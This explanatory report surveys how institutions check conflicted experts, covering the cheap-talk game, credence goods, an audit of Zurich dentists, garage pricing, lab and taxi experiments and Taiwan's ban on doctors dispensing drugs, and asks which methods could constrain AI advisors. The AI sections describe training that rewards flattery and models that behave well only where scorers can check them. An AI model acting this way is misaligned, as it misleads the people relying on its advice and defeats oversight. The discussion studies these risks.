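# How human institutions manage advice from conflicted or untrusted experts, and which of their methods could constrain an AI advisor

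## Conflicted advice and why it is hard to check

People often know too little to make a decision alone. A patient asks a dentist whether a tooth needs a crown. A court asks an engineer why a bridge fell, and an environmental regulator relies on an auditor's readings from a factory chimney. This report calls the party who knows more the advisor and the party who decides the client. A client may be a person or an institution, and an advisor may be a human expert or an AI system.

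An advisor has a conflict of interest when they gain from advice that is not best for the client. A dentist, for example, may earn more from fitting a crown than from leaving the tooth alone. Institutions defend against such conflicts by making advisors disclose their interests, holding them to legal duties of loyalty, paying for second opinions, setting opposing experts against each other in court, barring some professionals from selling what they prescribe, and choosing and checking advisors independently. Some of these defences work much better than others, and it is an open question which of them would constrain an AI advisor whose motives nobody can inspect.

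The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as the patient's health. A surgeon who owns shares in a company that makes artificial hips has a conflict even if the shares never affect a recommendation. The secondary interest can also be promotion, fame or a favour to a relative, but rules concentrate on money, mainly because it is easier to count.

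Professionals often resent this approach and ask others to look at their motives instead. The National Academies committee answers that outsiders usually cannot establish motives. A medical decision mixes many considerations and small judgments, the influence may be unconscious, and a serious inquiry into someone's reasons would be slow and intrusive. Professionals also commonly ask to be judged on their decisions, not their finances. The committee answers that many of the people affected cannot judge the decision, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. The strength of this second answer depends on the kind of advice.

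### Advice that the client can check now, later or never

A client can check some advice immediately. If a mathematician or a computer supplies a proof in a formal language, a small program can check it line by line. The client still has to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they care about, but does not have to trust the supplier.

A forecast is different because the client must act before the outcome is known. An economist who gives a recession a 70% chance is not proved wrong if no recession follows. A client therefore needs a long run of forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, and will have acted on many of them by then.

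Clients can never check some kinds of advice. Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, gives petrol as an ordinary good whose qualities everyone knows, clothes as a good that buyers inspect before buying, and wine as one that they judge by drinking it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, whose quality or necessity the client cannot judge even afterwards. If a car runs well after a repair, for example, the owner cannot tell whether it would have run just as well without it. Much of what doctors, lawyers, mechanics and financial advisors sell is of this kind, which lets them supply work that the client did not need.

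### The cheap-talk game

Economists call advice cheap talk when the advisor loses nothing by giving it and the client cannot verify it in time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis of how much a client can learn from such advice when the advisor's interests differ from the client's. The simplest version of the analysis needs only a few assumptions.

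The truth is a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and every value is equally likely. It could stand for how much treatment a patient needs, from none to the maximum. Only the advisor sees the state. The advisor sends the client a message, and the client then picks an action, also between 0 and 1. The client wants the action to equal the state. The advisor wants it to equal the state plus a fixed amount b, the bias, which both of them know. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted.

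Suppose first that the advisor reports the exact state and the client believes it. An advisor who sees 0.40 and has a bias of 0.12 wants the client to act at 0.52, and can get that by reporting 0.52, so honest reporting does not last. The client might respond by subtracting 0.12 from every report, but then the advisor does best by adding 0.24. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) makes the general point that the advisor adds back whatever the client discounts, on top of the bias. No discount is stable, though the advisor's words may still be worth something.

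A biased advisor's messages still have a little value. The argument that they are worthless assumes that each message must name a precise number. If the client responds to only a few different messages, the advisor can exaggerate only in large jumps, and a large jump may overshoot what the advisor wants.

If b = 0.12 again and the advisor can say only "low" or "high", the cut between the two messages must be below 0.5. With a cut at 0.5, a client who hears "low" acts at 0.25, the middle of the lower half, and a client who hears "high" acts at 0.75. But an advisor who sees 0.45 wants an action of 0.57, which is nearer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and so says "high". The same goes for every state between 0.38 and 0.5. The client would come to expect this, so the cut has to move down until there is no state in which the advisor prefers to send the wrong message.

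The cutoff settles at 0.26. The client now responds to "below 0.26" by acting at 0.13 and to "above 0.26" by acting at 0.63, the midpoints of the two intervals. An advisor who sees exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 from both actions, so this advisor is indifferent between the two messages. One who sees 0.20 wants 0.32 and prefers the low message, while one who sees 0.30 wants 0.42 and prefers the high one. Every advisor therefore tells the truth, but the client learns only whether the value is above or below 0.26.

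The same reasoning fixes the cuts for any bias. At each cut the advisor must be indifferent between the action below and the action above, which means that the cut plus b lies halfway between those two actions. Since each action is the midpoint of its interval, a little algebra shows that every interval must be 4b longer than the one beneath it. The advisor leans upward, and the higher messages stay unattractive to advisors with lower states only because they are vaguer. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, the lengths add up to 1 when

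N × L + 2b × N(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval needs a positive length, so N(N − 1) must be smaller than 1/(2b). For b = 0.12 that limit is about 4.17. Two intervals give 2, which fits, and three give 6, which does not. The largest possible number of intervals is

N = ⌈ −½ + ½ √(1 + 2/b) ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, worked out the exact cuts for several biases in order to test language models in the advisor's role. The last row of the table follows from the formula.

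| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Where the cuts fall | Client's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

An advisor whose bias is a quarter of the whole range can convey no information. Even if the bias is only 0.01, the client cannot tell a state of 0.75 from one of 0.99.

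The advisor loses from this too. With b = 0.12, an advisor whom the client could trust to be exact would have an average loss of 0.0144, the square of the bias. In the two-message outcome, the advisor's average loss is 0.0496. Advisors would be better off if they could commit to honesty in advance, but the game has no way for them to do so. Honest and half-honest professionals therefore have their own reason to accept outside rules.

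The table shows the most informative outcome, but there is always a worse one, called "babbling", in which the client ignores the advisor, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such interval outcomes exist, and the theorem stands. An advisor can also be fully honest when the possible answers are few and far apart. *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) uses a state that can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. If the four are equally likely, an advisor with a bias under ⅛ gains nothing by lying, because the next answer up is further from what the advisor wants than the truth is. Farrell and Rabin also point out that real people are more truthful than the theory predicts. The game is best read as a baseline for what a client can count on when only self-interest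 keeps the advisor honest.

### What an institution can change

An institution that cannot see or change an advisor's motives can still change the advisor's situation. It has roughly six ways to do this, and the game gives some idea of what each can achieve.

- Who picks and pays the advisor. This acts on b directly. An auditor who depends on the audited company for next year's contract has a reason to please it, and an auditor whom a third party assigns and pays has less of one.

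- What the advisor may sell. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whatever her ability; her word about her ability then tells the employer nothing. A seller with one product is in the same position. But Wolitzky gives an example with two products in which the seller earns the same from either. The seller can now credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. So it can be enough to make the advisor indifferent between the options, without banning sales altogether.

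- What the client learns about the conflict. The game suggests caution here. The client in it already knows b to the last decimal, which is more than any disclosure form provides, and still gets only coarse advice. Knowing the bias protects the client from being fooled without making the advisor any more precise.

- Who else the client hears. If two advisors both see the state, and the client can answer any disagreement with an action that both of them dislike, then both can do best by reporting the truth. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and adds that the assumption is not necessarily realistic. It also fails if the two can agree on a lie beforehand, or tend to make the same mistakes.

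- What someone checks later. An independent repeat of even a small sample of an advisor's work turns some unverifiable advice into advice that the client, or someone acting for the client, can verify after all.

- What the law or a professional body punishes. A fine or a lawsuit puts a price on lying, so that talk is no longer cheap. Punishment needs evidence, though, and for credence goods the evidence rarely turns up unless somebody has gone looking for it.

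None of these methods requires anyone to know what the advisor is thinking, so they are worth considering for AI advisors.

### An advisor made by training

Most AI advisors are language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word fragment. To produce an answer, a computer runs the function, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the numbers by training the model in two stages. They first adjust the numbers so that the function gets better at predicting the next fragment in a vast body of existing writing. Then the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. This second stage turns a text predictor into an advisor. High-scoring answers are mostly good advice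 if the scorer can tell good advice from bad, but if the scorer can't, like a patient in a dentist's chair, training makes whatever the scorer found convincing more likely, and that may include flattery.

A user can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer does not establish what training has led the model to pursue, because the same function produces the answer and the same scoring shaped it. An explanation can score well by sounding sensible whether or not it describes the computation that led to the advice. Past good behaviour is not conclusive either. A model that pursues the client's health and one that pursues the scorer's approval will give identical answers wherever the scorer can tell good advice from bad, and may differ only where the scorer cannot. Developers can read every number inside a model, a level of access no one has to a surgeon's mind, but they do not yet have a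 reliable way to identify the model's goals from those numbers.

An AI advisor can therefore acquire a bias because the company that deploys it wants one, or unintentionally during training. As examples of the first kind, Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention sellers that prefer a purchase, recommendation systems designed to increase engagement, and assistants whose objective overlaps only partly with the user's welfare. A client can guess at such a bias from the company's business. When the bias comes from training, even the developer may not know its size or direction. The client in the cheap-talk game could work out what "above 0.26" meant only because the client knew b, so the game, if anything, understates how hard it is to interpret advice when the bias is unknown.

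The question matters most where people still make the decisions but depend on AI advice to make them. Language models already summarise job applications, explain legal clauses and recommend actions from records that the user has not read. Having a human sign the decision may offer little protection, because, as Farrell and Rabin observe, a listener who lets the action depend on the speaker's word has in effect delegated the action to the speaker. That is harmless when their interests coincide, but the person signing may be unable to tell whether they do. Ignoring the advice can also make decisions less accurate. With a bias of 0.12, a client who stops listening acts at 0.5 every time, and the average squared error rises from 0.035 to 0.083.

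## Swiss dentists and treatment the patient did not need

In 2016 a man in his twenties visited 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich and asked each for a check-up. He had a small patch of decay between two teeth, which had not got past the enamel. Swiss dental guidelines advise against filling such a patch. Four dentists who examined him for the researchers independently agreed that he should keep brushing and have it looked at again in a year. Fifty of the 180, or 28%, recommended at least one filling.

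Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) designed the experiment in *Health Services as Credence Goods* this way because overtreatment is hard to find in ordinary records. Hospital data can show that doctors operate more often when operations pay better, but not whether a particular patient needed the operation. In this experiment, the researchers knew before each visit whether the patient needed treatment.

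The study's dentists were a random sample of the 865 in the canton. Finding a patient who had the right kind of tooth and was willing to attend 180 appointments took more than 6,000 emails. He gave every dentist the same x-ray and said that a dental hygiene practice had taken it and suggested a check-up, which is common in Switzerland. The four reference dentists confirmed during and after the study that his teeth had not changed.

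The dentists who wanted to treat the patient each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth. Their estimates for the unnecessary work averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550.

### Who recommended the fillings

On half the visits the patient wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. On the other half he wore cheap clothes, carried an old backpack and said he was a translation student doing an internship. On half the visits of each kind, he also told the dentist that he had uploaded his x-ray, out of curiosity, to a website where dentists give free opinions, and that he had not heard back yet. The dentist then knew that another opinion was probably coming, but not what it would be.

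| Unnecessary filling recommended | No mention of another opinion | Another opinion on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Patient looks poorer | 17 of 45 visits (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Patient looks richer | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

Dentists recommended fillings less often when the patient wore a suit than when he appeared as a student, so they were not simply selling more to people who could pay more. Perhaps dentists identify with a patient like themselves, or hope to keep him for years. They may also doubt that the student will come back in a year, so they recommend filling the tooth now to be safe. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the difference between the two roles amounts to only eight visits.

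Mentioning the website made no statistically significant difference. This is a little surprising, since a dentist would presumably be more careful when a colleague is about to look at the same x-ray. But the website offered only advice and would not take the patient's business away, and dentists may have felt able to explain away any disagreement. The remark may also have cost the patient money. Dentists billed for diagnostic extras he did not need on 18 of the 90 visits where he mentioned the website and on 9 of the 90 where he did not, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

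Waiting times give more evidence about motive. The dentists who recommended a filling had offered the patient an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, and the others after 9.8. For each extra day of waiting, the chance of an unnecessary recommendation was about one percentage point lower. Unlike a busy dentist, one with an empty diary can fit in a filling without giving up other work.

The number of other dentists nearby made no difference. Health economists have often used the density of doctors in an area to gauge how short of work they are, and have looked for extra treatment where density is high. In Zurich, busy and idle dentists practised side by side at every level of density, so density is a poor guide to which of them need the work. The practice's general price level did not matter either. Swiss law requires practices to display their prices, but only 39% did. Those that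 did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling, perhaps because dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others.

Gottschalk and colleagues kept the main findings in the version they published in 2020. It is less certain how much of the 28% was dishonesty. The experiment did not randomize waiting times, and a dentist who reads x-rays badly might have a short waiting list because patients stay away. The reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error, and error alone would not explain why dentists recommended fewer fillings when the same patient wore a good suit. But the experiment used one patient with one borderline-looking complaint, so the figure does not estimate how many fillings in general are unnecessary.

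### Three kinds of fraud

Fillings, like car repairs, are credence goods. By the early 2000s, economists had written many, often contradictory, models of such goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) showed that most of the contradictions came from a few differences in assumptions.

In the model, the client has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, and a costly treatment cures both. The client is satisfied in three of the four possible combinations of problem and treatment. Only a client who has a major problem and gets the cheap treatment finds out that something went wrong.

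The expert can cheat in three ways. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates them with a leaking car radiator. A mechanic overtreats by replacing the whole radiator when a new gasket would have fixed the leak. He undertreats by replacing only the gasket when the radiator needs replacing, so the leak soon returns. He overcharges by replacing the gasket and billing for a radiator. Overcharging only moves money from client to mechanic, but people who expect it may put off repairs they need.

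Two conditions limit how the mechanic can cheat. Under liability, the mechanic must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability means the client can see and prove what the mechanic did, which rules out overcharging. The old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot is an attempt at verifiability. Neither condition directly rules out overtreatment, so in the model prices have to prevent it.

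### Why equal margins make honesty free

Suppose that the cheap repair costs a garage €50 and the costly one €250, and that a working car is worth €600 to its owner. Four faults in ten are major. The owner can verify the repair but has no legal claim if it fails, so the garage can overtreat or undertreat but cannot overcharge. The owner sees the garage's price list before handing over the car, and accepts whatever repair the garage then recommends. (To keep the sums short, diagnosis costs nothing here.)

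| Price of cheap / costly repair | Garage's margin on each | What a selfish garage does | Owner's average gain | Garage's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 / €400 | €50 / €150 | Always the costly repair | €200 | €150 |
| €200 / €300 | €150 / €50 | Always the cheap repair | €160 | €150 |
| €150 / €350 | €100 / €100 | The repair the car needs | €370 | €100 |
| €320 / €520 | €270 / €270 | The repair the car needs | €200 | €270 |

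With the prices in the top row, the garage earns €100 more from the costly repair whatever the fault, so it never recommends the cheap one. The owner always pays €400 and gets a working car. With the prices in the next row, the garage earns more from the cheap repair, and four cars in ten still do not run. When the margins are equal, the garage earns the same from either repair, so it has no reason to lie and its diagnosis is worth listening to.

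A garage would choose such prices voluntarily if owners could work out its incentives from the price list. An owner who sees prices of €100 and €400 expects to get the expensive repair every time and gains €200. If the garage charged €320 and €520 instead, the owner would be just as well off on average, and the garage would earn €270 per car instead of €150. The extra €120 is the average amount per car that it used to waste by doing a repair that cost it €250 on the six cars in ten that needed only a €50 one. If several garages compete, each can win customers by sharing this saving with them, which pushes both margins down together.

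Liability without verifiability leads to different prices. If a garage must get the car running but the owner cannot check what work was done, it will do the cheapest repair that is good enough and bill for the costly one. It will not overtreat, because that would cost it another €200 without adding to the bill. Owners expect this and consider only the higher price, so in effect each garage has a single price. Competition lowers this price to the average cost of an honest repair, €130. With a single price, a garage gains nothing by lying about the work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's real-world example is the American health maintenance organisation, which treats its members for a fixed fee, though they concede that this view of such organisations may be naive.

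A garage can charge a single price only if clients stay where they got their diagnosis. At €130, owners with minor faults subsidise owners with major ones. If owners can shop around cheaply, a rival can offer only the cheap repair at €60 and attract those with minor faults, leaving the first garage with cars that cost it €250 each. Owners with major faults may then pay for two diagnoses. The model avoids this by assuming that clients stay with the garage once the diagnosis is done, which is reasonable where, in Darby and Karni's words, it is easier to do the repair "while the transmission or belly is open".

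If neither liability nor verifiability holds, the garage always does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. Owners who understand this may leave the car broken.

Zurich's dentists earned very unequal margins on different treatments. A Swiss practice sets its prices by multiplying each service's official number of points by a point value it chooses, so it can only raise or lower all its prices in proportion. A dentist who advised the test patient to keep brushing earned a consultation fee, on average 93 francs, while one who recommended fillings stood to earn several hundred francs more. Neither liability nor verifiability prevents unnecessary fillings, because the filled tooth works and the patient can see that it was filled. It is hard to imagine a tariff that pays as much for leaving a tooth alone as for drilling it, which is one reason some reforms instead stop the person who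 prescribes a treatment from selling it.

### The theory in the laboratory

The equal-margin argument depends on clients being able to work out an expert's incentives from a price list. It also depends on experts choosing honesty when honesty and dishonesty pay the same, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that experts do. In 2011 they and Matthias Sutter tested the theory with 936 students, who played sellers and buyers for real money.

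In each of 16 rounds, a buyer needed either low or high quality, with equal probability, and did not know which. The buyer gained 10 points if the quality supplied was sufficient. Low quality cost the seller 2 points and high quality cost 6. The seller posted a price for each quality, and the buyer accepted or walked away. If the buyer accepted, the seller learned which quality the buyer needed, then supplied low or high quality and charged for it. If the buyer walked away, each got 1.6 points.

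For selfish players, the theory predicts no trade at all when neither liability nor verifiability holds. The seller would always supply low quality, which is worth 5 points on average to a buyer who may need either. Prices were whole numbers, so a buyer giving up 1.6 points to trade would pay at most 3. That leaves the seller 1 point after costs, less than the 1.6 from staying out. With either condition in force, everyone should trade and sellers should always supply what the buyer needs. Dulleck and colleagues found something else:

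| Condition | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment, when high quality needed | Overtreatment, when low quality needed | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Not possible | 2% | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | Not possible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Not possible | 3% | Not possible |

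Liability worked almost as well as predicted, but verifiability had no measurable effect. When sellers were not liable, buyers earned about 1 point a round on average, less than if they had never traded.

One cause was the prices sellers posted. With verifiability, they should have charged 6 for low quality and 10 for high, for a margin of 4 on each. Only about 4% of the price lists had equal margins. The most common list was 6 and 8, which looks fair because an honest seller would split the gains equally with the buyer. But the seller earns 4 points on low quality and only 2 on high, and so has a reason to undertreat.

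Equal margins did not produce honesty either. Sellers who posted them overtreated 40% of the buyers who needed only low quality. That figure comes from few transactions, but it has a plausible explanation. The most popular equal-margin prices were 4 and 8. At those prices the seller earns 2 points either way, while the buyer gains 6 from low quality and 2 from high. A seller who dislikes seeing the buyer earn more can therefore equalize their earnings, without giving up any points, by supplying high quality. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in a survey of such experiments, report a follow-up with 128 participants in which fewer than a quarter behaved purely selfishly. Some of the rest cared about the buyer's earnings, and others were envious or spiteful. Because equal margins let the seller earn the same by being honest or spiteful, the result depends on the seller's attitude toward the buyer.

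Other sellers treated buyers better than the theory predicts. With neither condition in force, 27% supplied the right quality in every round, although low quality would always have been cheaper. With verifiability alone, 16% did. Their conduct was a little less good than these figures suggest. Fewer than half of the possible trades took place, so a typical seller traded only three or four times with a buyer who needed high quality, and with an 88% overcharging rate, many sellers who supplied the right quality must also have overcharged.

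Competition and reputation, the usual remedies in ordinary markets, helped little. When buyers could choose among four sellers, prices fell and trade rose from 45% to 73%, but sellers undertreated at least as often as before and the share of possible gains achieved did not improve. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment did not change. A buyer who needed only low quality cannot detect a seller who always supplies it, so a bad seller's reputation suffers only some of the time.

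Mechanics seem to differ only modestly from students. In a repeat of the experiment with 96 car mechanics as sellers, liability again helped and verifiability again did not. The mechanics at first supplied more unnecessary quality than the students, perhaps out of habit, since mechanics hear about repairs that fail but rarely about repairs that weren't needed.

Liability is harder to impose outside a laboratory. A court can more easily establish that a car does not start than that a patient's headache persists. Even when a repaired car breaks down again, the cause may be its owner's neglect. Buyers also paid more for the protection, an average of 7.8 points with liability compared with 7.1 without either condition.

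### Taxis and notebook computers

A taxi ride in a strange city is a credence good whose quality researchers can measure with a GPS receiver. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Loukas Balafoutas had undercover passengers take 348 taxi rides in Athens. In groups of three, the passengers took separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination, one after another. One passenger gave only the destination, in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English.

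Drivers took both kinds of passenger who seemed not to know the city, the out-of-town Greek and the foreigner, on longer routes than the local. The detours were about the same length for both and added less than €1 to the fare on average. Overcharging depended more on whether the passenger seemed likely to know the tariff. Greek fares are the same nationwide, so a Greek from out of town might well know them, but a foreigner probably would not. Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers, and an overcharged passenger paid about €3, or 25%, too much.

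Still, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare for the route they took, even though they were one-off customers and the drivers kept whatever they could get. The model doesn't explain this honesty. It does explain why many European capitals now have fixed fares between the airport and the centre, because drivers gain nothing from a detour or a surcharge when there is a single price.

A client may also have little reason to care about the bill. In a 2016 experiment in Austria, researchers took computers to repair shops and told some of the shops that an insurer would pay. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the shops charged insured notebook owners about 80% more. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer add that most of the excess was for working hours, with some for unnecessary parts. A customer who was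 not in the workshop can check the hours less easily than anything else on the bill.

### Lies and honest mistakes

*Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing seller with one who minds lying to some degree. In its model, the expert makes a diagnosis and then names a treatment and a price, as a mechanic does over the phone. The expert must solve the problem, but the client cannot see how. An expert who calls a mild problem severe gains the difference between the prices for mild and severe problems, but feels some guilt, which varies from person to person. Experts lie when the extra money outweighs their guilt.

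In their laboratory test, about 60% of the experts who saw a mild problem called it severe. Only 5.45% of the experts always told the truth, even when honesty lost them money. This is far below the 27% of sellers who always supplied the right quality in 2011, but that figure measures whether sellers gave the right treatment, which is a separate habit from telling the truth about it.

Clients in the new experiment accepted about 80% of the high-price offers. They rejected more offers as the price rose, which put some limit on how much a liar could charge. On average, clients still gained from the deal.

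Experts in the 2026 model can also make honest mistakes. They always recognise a severe problem but sometimes mistake a mild one for severe. Suppose that a third of all problems are severe and that experts misread one mild problem in five. Then an honest expert who says "severe" is right only 71% of the time. If 60% of experts also exaggerate the mild problems they do recognise, only 42% of all "severe" diagnoses are right. A client, or a researcher posing as a patient, would hear "severe" whether the expert was correct, mistaken or exaggerating.

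The equal-margin result also no longer holds when diagnosis is uncertain. In an experiment with 576 participants, Balafoutas and colleagues gave some experts a diagnosis that was right only 70% of the time and fined them 50 points for undertreating. At one set of prices, the margin was 40 points on either treatment. Four problems in ten were major, so when the test indicated a minor problem, there was still a 22% chance that it was major. An expert who trusted the test therefore faced an expected fine of about 11 points, and a selfish expert would do better by giving everyone the costly treatment to avoid it. As the theory predicted, experts chose the efficient treatment less often when the diagnosis was unreliable, and clients were less willing to deal with them. Insurance made treatment even less efficient, but it raised the total gains because more clients came forward.

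## Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

Some governments have tried to prevent overtreatment by barring whoever makes the diagnosis from selling the treatment. Drugs are a natural place to start, because a pharmacist can fill a prescription without repeating the examination. In much of East Asia, though, doctors used to both prescribe and sell drugs, and public insurance made selling them profitable.

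### Where the margin came from

Japanese doctors have traditionally dispensed the medicines they prescribe. The government tried to separate the two roles after the Second World War, but the doctors' association defeated the plan, and in 1995 doctors still dispensed 80% of drugs. The government fixed each drug's retail price but let suppliers decide what to charge doctors, who kept the difference. *Experts' Agency Problems* (Iizuka 2001) puts this margin at $43,000 per physician in 1996.

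The government tried to shrink doctors' margin. From 1992 it periodically reset each retail price to the average wholesale price plus a share of the old retail price. This share was 15% at first and 10% by 1997. Under the 10% rule, a drug that retailed at 100 yen and cost doctors 78 would fall to 88. But a seller who wanted to keep doctors interested could cut the wholesale price again, and wholesale prices almost always stayed below retail.

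Taiwan's national insurance, which began in 1995, paid clinics a flat NT$30 (about $1) a day for drugs on most visits, whichever drugs they supplied. By unofficial estimates, half of the drug fees were profit. In the late 1990s, Taiwanese doctors dispensed drugs at about 97% of visits. South Korea's insurer also paid set prices for drugs, and clinics that bought the drugs for less kept the difference. In China, the state cut its funding of hospitals in the 1980s, kept consultation fees low and let hospitals add 15% to the wholesale price of drugs. By the mid-1990s, drugs made up more than half of Chinese hospital spending.

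### Did the margin change what doctors prescribed?

Japanese doctors might prescribe many drugs because they prefer pills to surgery, rather than because they profit from selling them. To test whether profit mattered, Iizuka studied more than 40 brands of blood-pressure drug with different margins, using a model in which doctors weigh their own margin against each drug's quality and its price to the patient. Iizuka found that doctors favoured drugs with higher margins, and estimated in the 2001 draft that removing the margin would reduce the quantity prescribed by up to 14% and spending by up to 21%.

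The draft also estimates that doctors would impose up to 79 cents of extra cost on a non-elderly patient to earn another dollar. A doctor who cared only about profit would accept any cost to the patient, so this limit shows partial loyalty. The article Iizuka published in 2007 likewise concludes that doctors responded more to patients' out-of-pocket costs than to their own margins. But *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (2012), also by Iizuka, finds that doctors often ignored what patients would save with a generic and responded to the difference in margin between the generic and the brand.

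These estimates depend on a model of how doctors choose, but an experiment in China varied the profit directly. In *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2012) sent actors to doctors who earned part of their income from drug sales. Some actors arranged to buy their medicine elsewhere, which removed the doctor's profit from prescribing it. Other variations tested whether doctors prescribed antibiotics because they thought patients wanted them or because they thought the drugs would help. The study, published in a journal in 2014 as *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, attributes antibiotic overuse largely to money. A token gift such as a pen also changed how doctors behaved, so profit from drug sales is not the only incentive that matters.

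Patients could partly protect themselves. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang had one actor in each pair ask a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. Doctors prescribed that actor fewer antibiotics and cheaper treatment, though the conversation went less well.

### Taiwan's rule and its exception

In March 1997 Taiwan began banning clinics from dispensing drugs, first in Taipei and Kaohsiung, then in Taichung and Chiayi a year later. Doctors had protested for years, and the government made concessions. Clinics could still dispense to young children, the elderly and patients with various urgent conditions. More importantly, a clinic that employed an on-site pharmacist could continue selling drugs and keep the profit.

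The rule took effect city by city, so insurance claims allow a fairly clean comparison between cities with and without it. Hsinchu and Tainan, where the rule did not yet apply, show what would probably have happened without it. The averages below cover the three months before and the three months after the rule took effect.

| Clinics | Visits with no prescription | Drug spending per visit |
|---|---|---|
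| Taipei and Kaohsiung, no pharmacist | 4.7% → 20.9% | $3.21 → $2.88 |
| Taipei and Kaohsiung, own pharmacist | 1.6% → 3.2% | $3.34 → $3.33 |
| Hsinchu and Tainan, same months of 1996–97 | 2.7% → 3.8% | $3.19 → $3.24 |
| Taichung and Chiayi, no pharmacist | 3.9% → 32.6% | $3.44 → $2.29 |
| Taichung and Chiayi, own pharmacist | 1.8% → 3.4% | $3.58 → $3.68 |
| Hsinchu and Tainan, same months of 1997–98 | 2.6% → 3.7% | $3.31 → $3.36 |

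After the rule, the number of patients who were prescribed no drugs rose sharply where doctors lost their profit on drug sales, but barely changed where they kept it. The two groups were not identical, because clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist, but their prescribing had followed similar trends before the rule.

Most clinics in these cities took the exception. Almost none had employed a pharmacist before, and soon afterwards about two thirds of those in Taipei and Kaohsiung did. Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, set out the calculation a clinic faces. Hiring pays if

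N > F / m,

where N is the number of patients, F the fixed cost of the pharmacy, and m the extra profit per patient from keeping the drug sales. If half of the $3.20 or so that a clinic received for drugs per visit was profit, m was about $1.60. Pharmacists' average pay rose from $625 a month in 1997 to $1,870 in 2001 as clinics and pharmacies competed for them. On salary alone, a clinic would need about 390 visits a month to break even at the lower figure and about 1,170 at the higher one. In Taipei and Kaohsiung, 10% of clinics with fewer than 400 monthly visits hired a pharmacist, compared with 95% of those with 2,000 or more. The exception thus removed from the rule the clinics that saw the most patients.

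Total spending did not fall measurably, even in clinics without a pharmacist. Drug spending in Taipei and Kaohsiung fell by 38 cents a visit relative to the comparison cities. But the government had raised consultation fees to placate doctors and dispensing fees to attract pharmacists, which added 28 and 11 cents, offsetting the savings. In effect, the insurer fully compensated doctors for giving up drug sales. The change may still be worthwhile for patients who avoid unnecessary antibiotics.

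Chen and colleagues followed the policy across the whole country until 2000 and found much smaller effects. They compared clinics that had no pharmacy at the start with clinics in the same municipality that already had one. The rule cut drug spending by 7.1% at clinics that never added a pharmacy, and by 5.2% at all clinics that began without one, including the 38% that later added it. Across all clinics, drug spending fell by 1.7% and total spending by 0.5%.

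Two of their checks make it likely that the rule caused these changes. Drug spending on the young and the elderly, whom the rule exempted, did not change. Patients who liked getting drugs on the spot also did not leave the clinics that had stopped selling them in large numbers; only 347 people in a panel of 200,000 switched to a clinic with a pharmacy. The early estimates may have been larger because they covered a few cities for a few months. The average saving in Taipei and Kaohsiung was 38 cents a visit over three months, but 29 cents over nine.

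Doctors also ordered slightly more diagnostic tests, which the rule did not cover. Chen and colleagues had expected this because, in their model, a doctor earns income from every unnecessary service but dislikes overtreating, and the dislike grows with the total amount of overtreatment. A doctor who stops overprescribing drugs therefore minds unnecessary tests less and orders a few more.

Chen and colleagues looked at whether patients get better care when a doctor and a pharmacist work under one roof, which could justify the exception, and found no such benefit. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were no better at keeping themselves supplied with medicine when the clinic had its own pharmacy, and they had no fewer preventable complications.

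### South Korea and China

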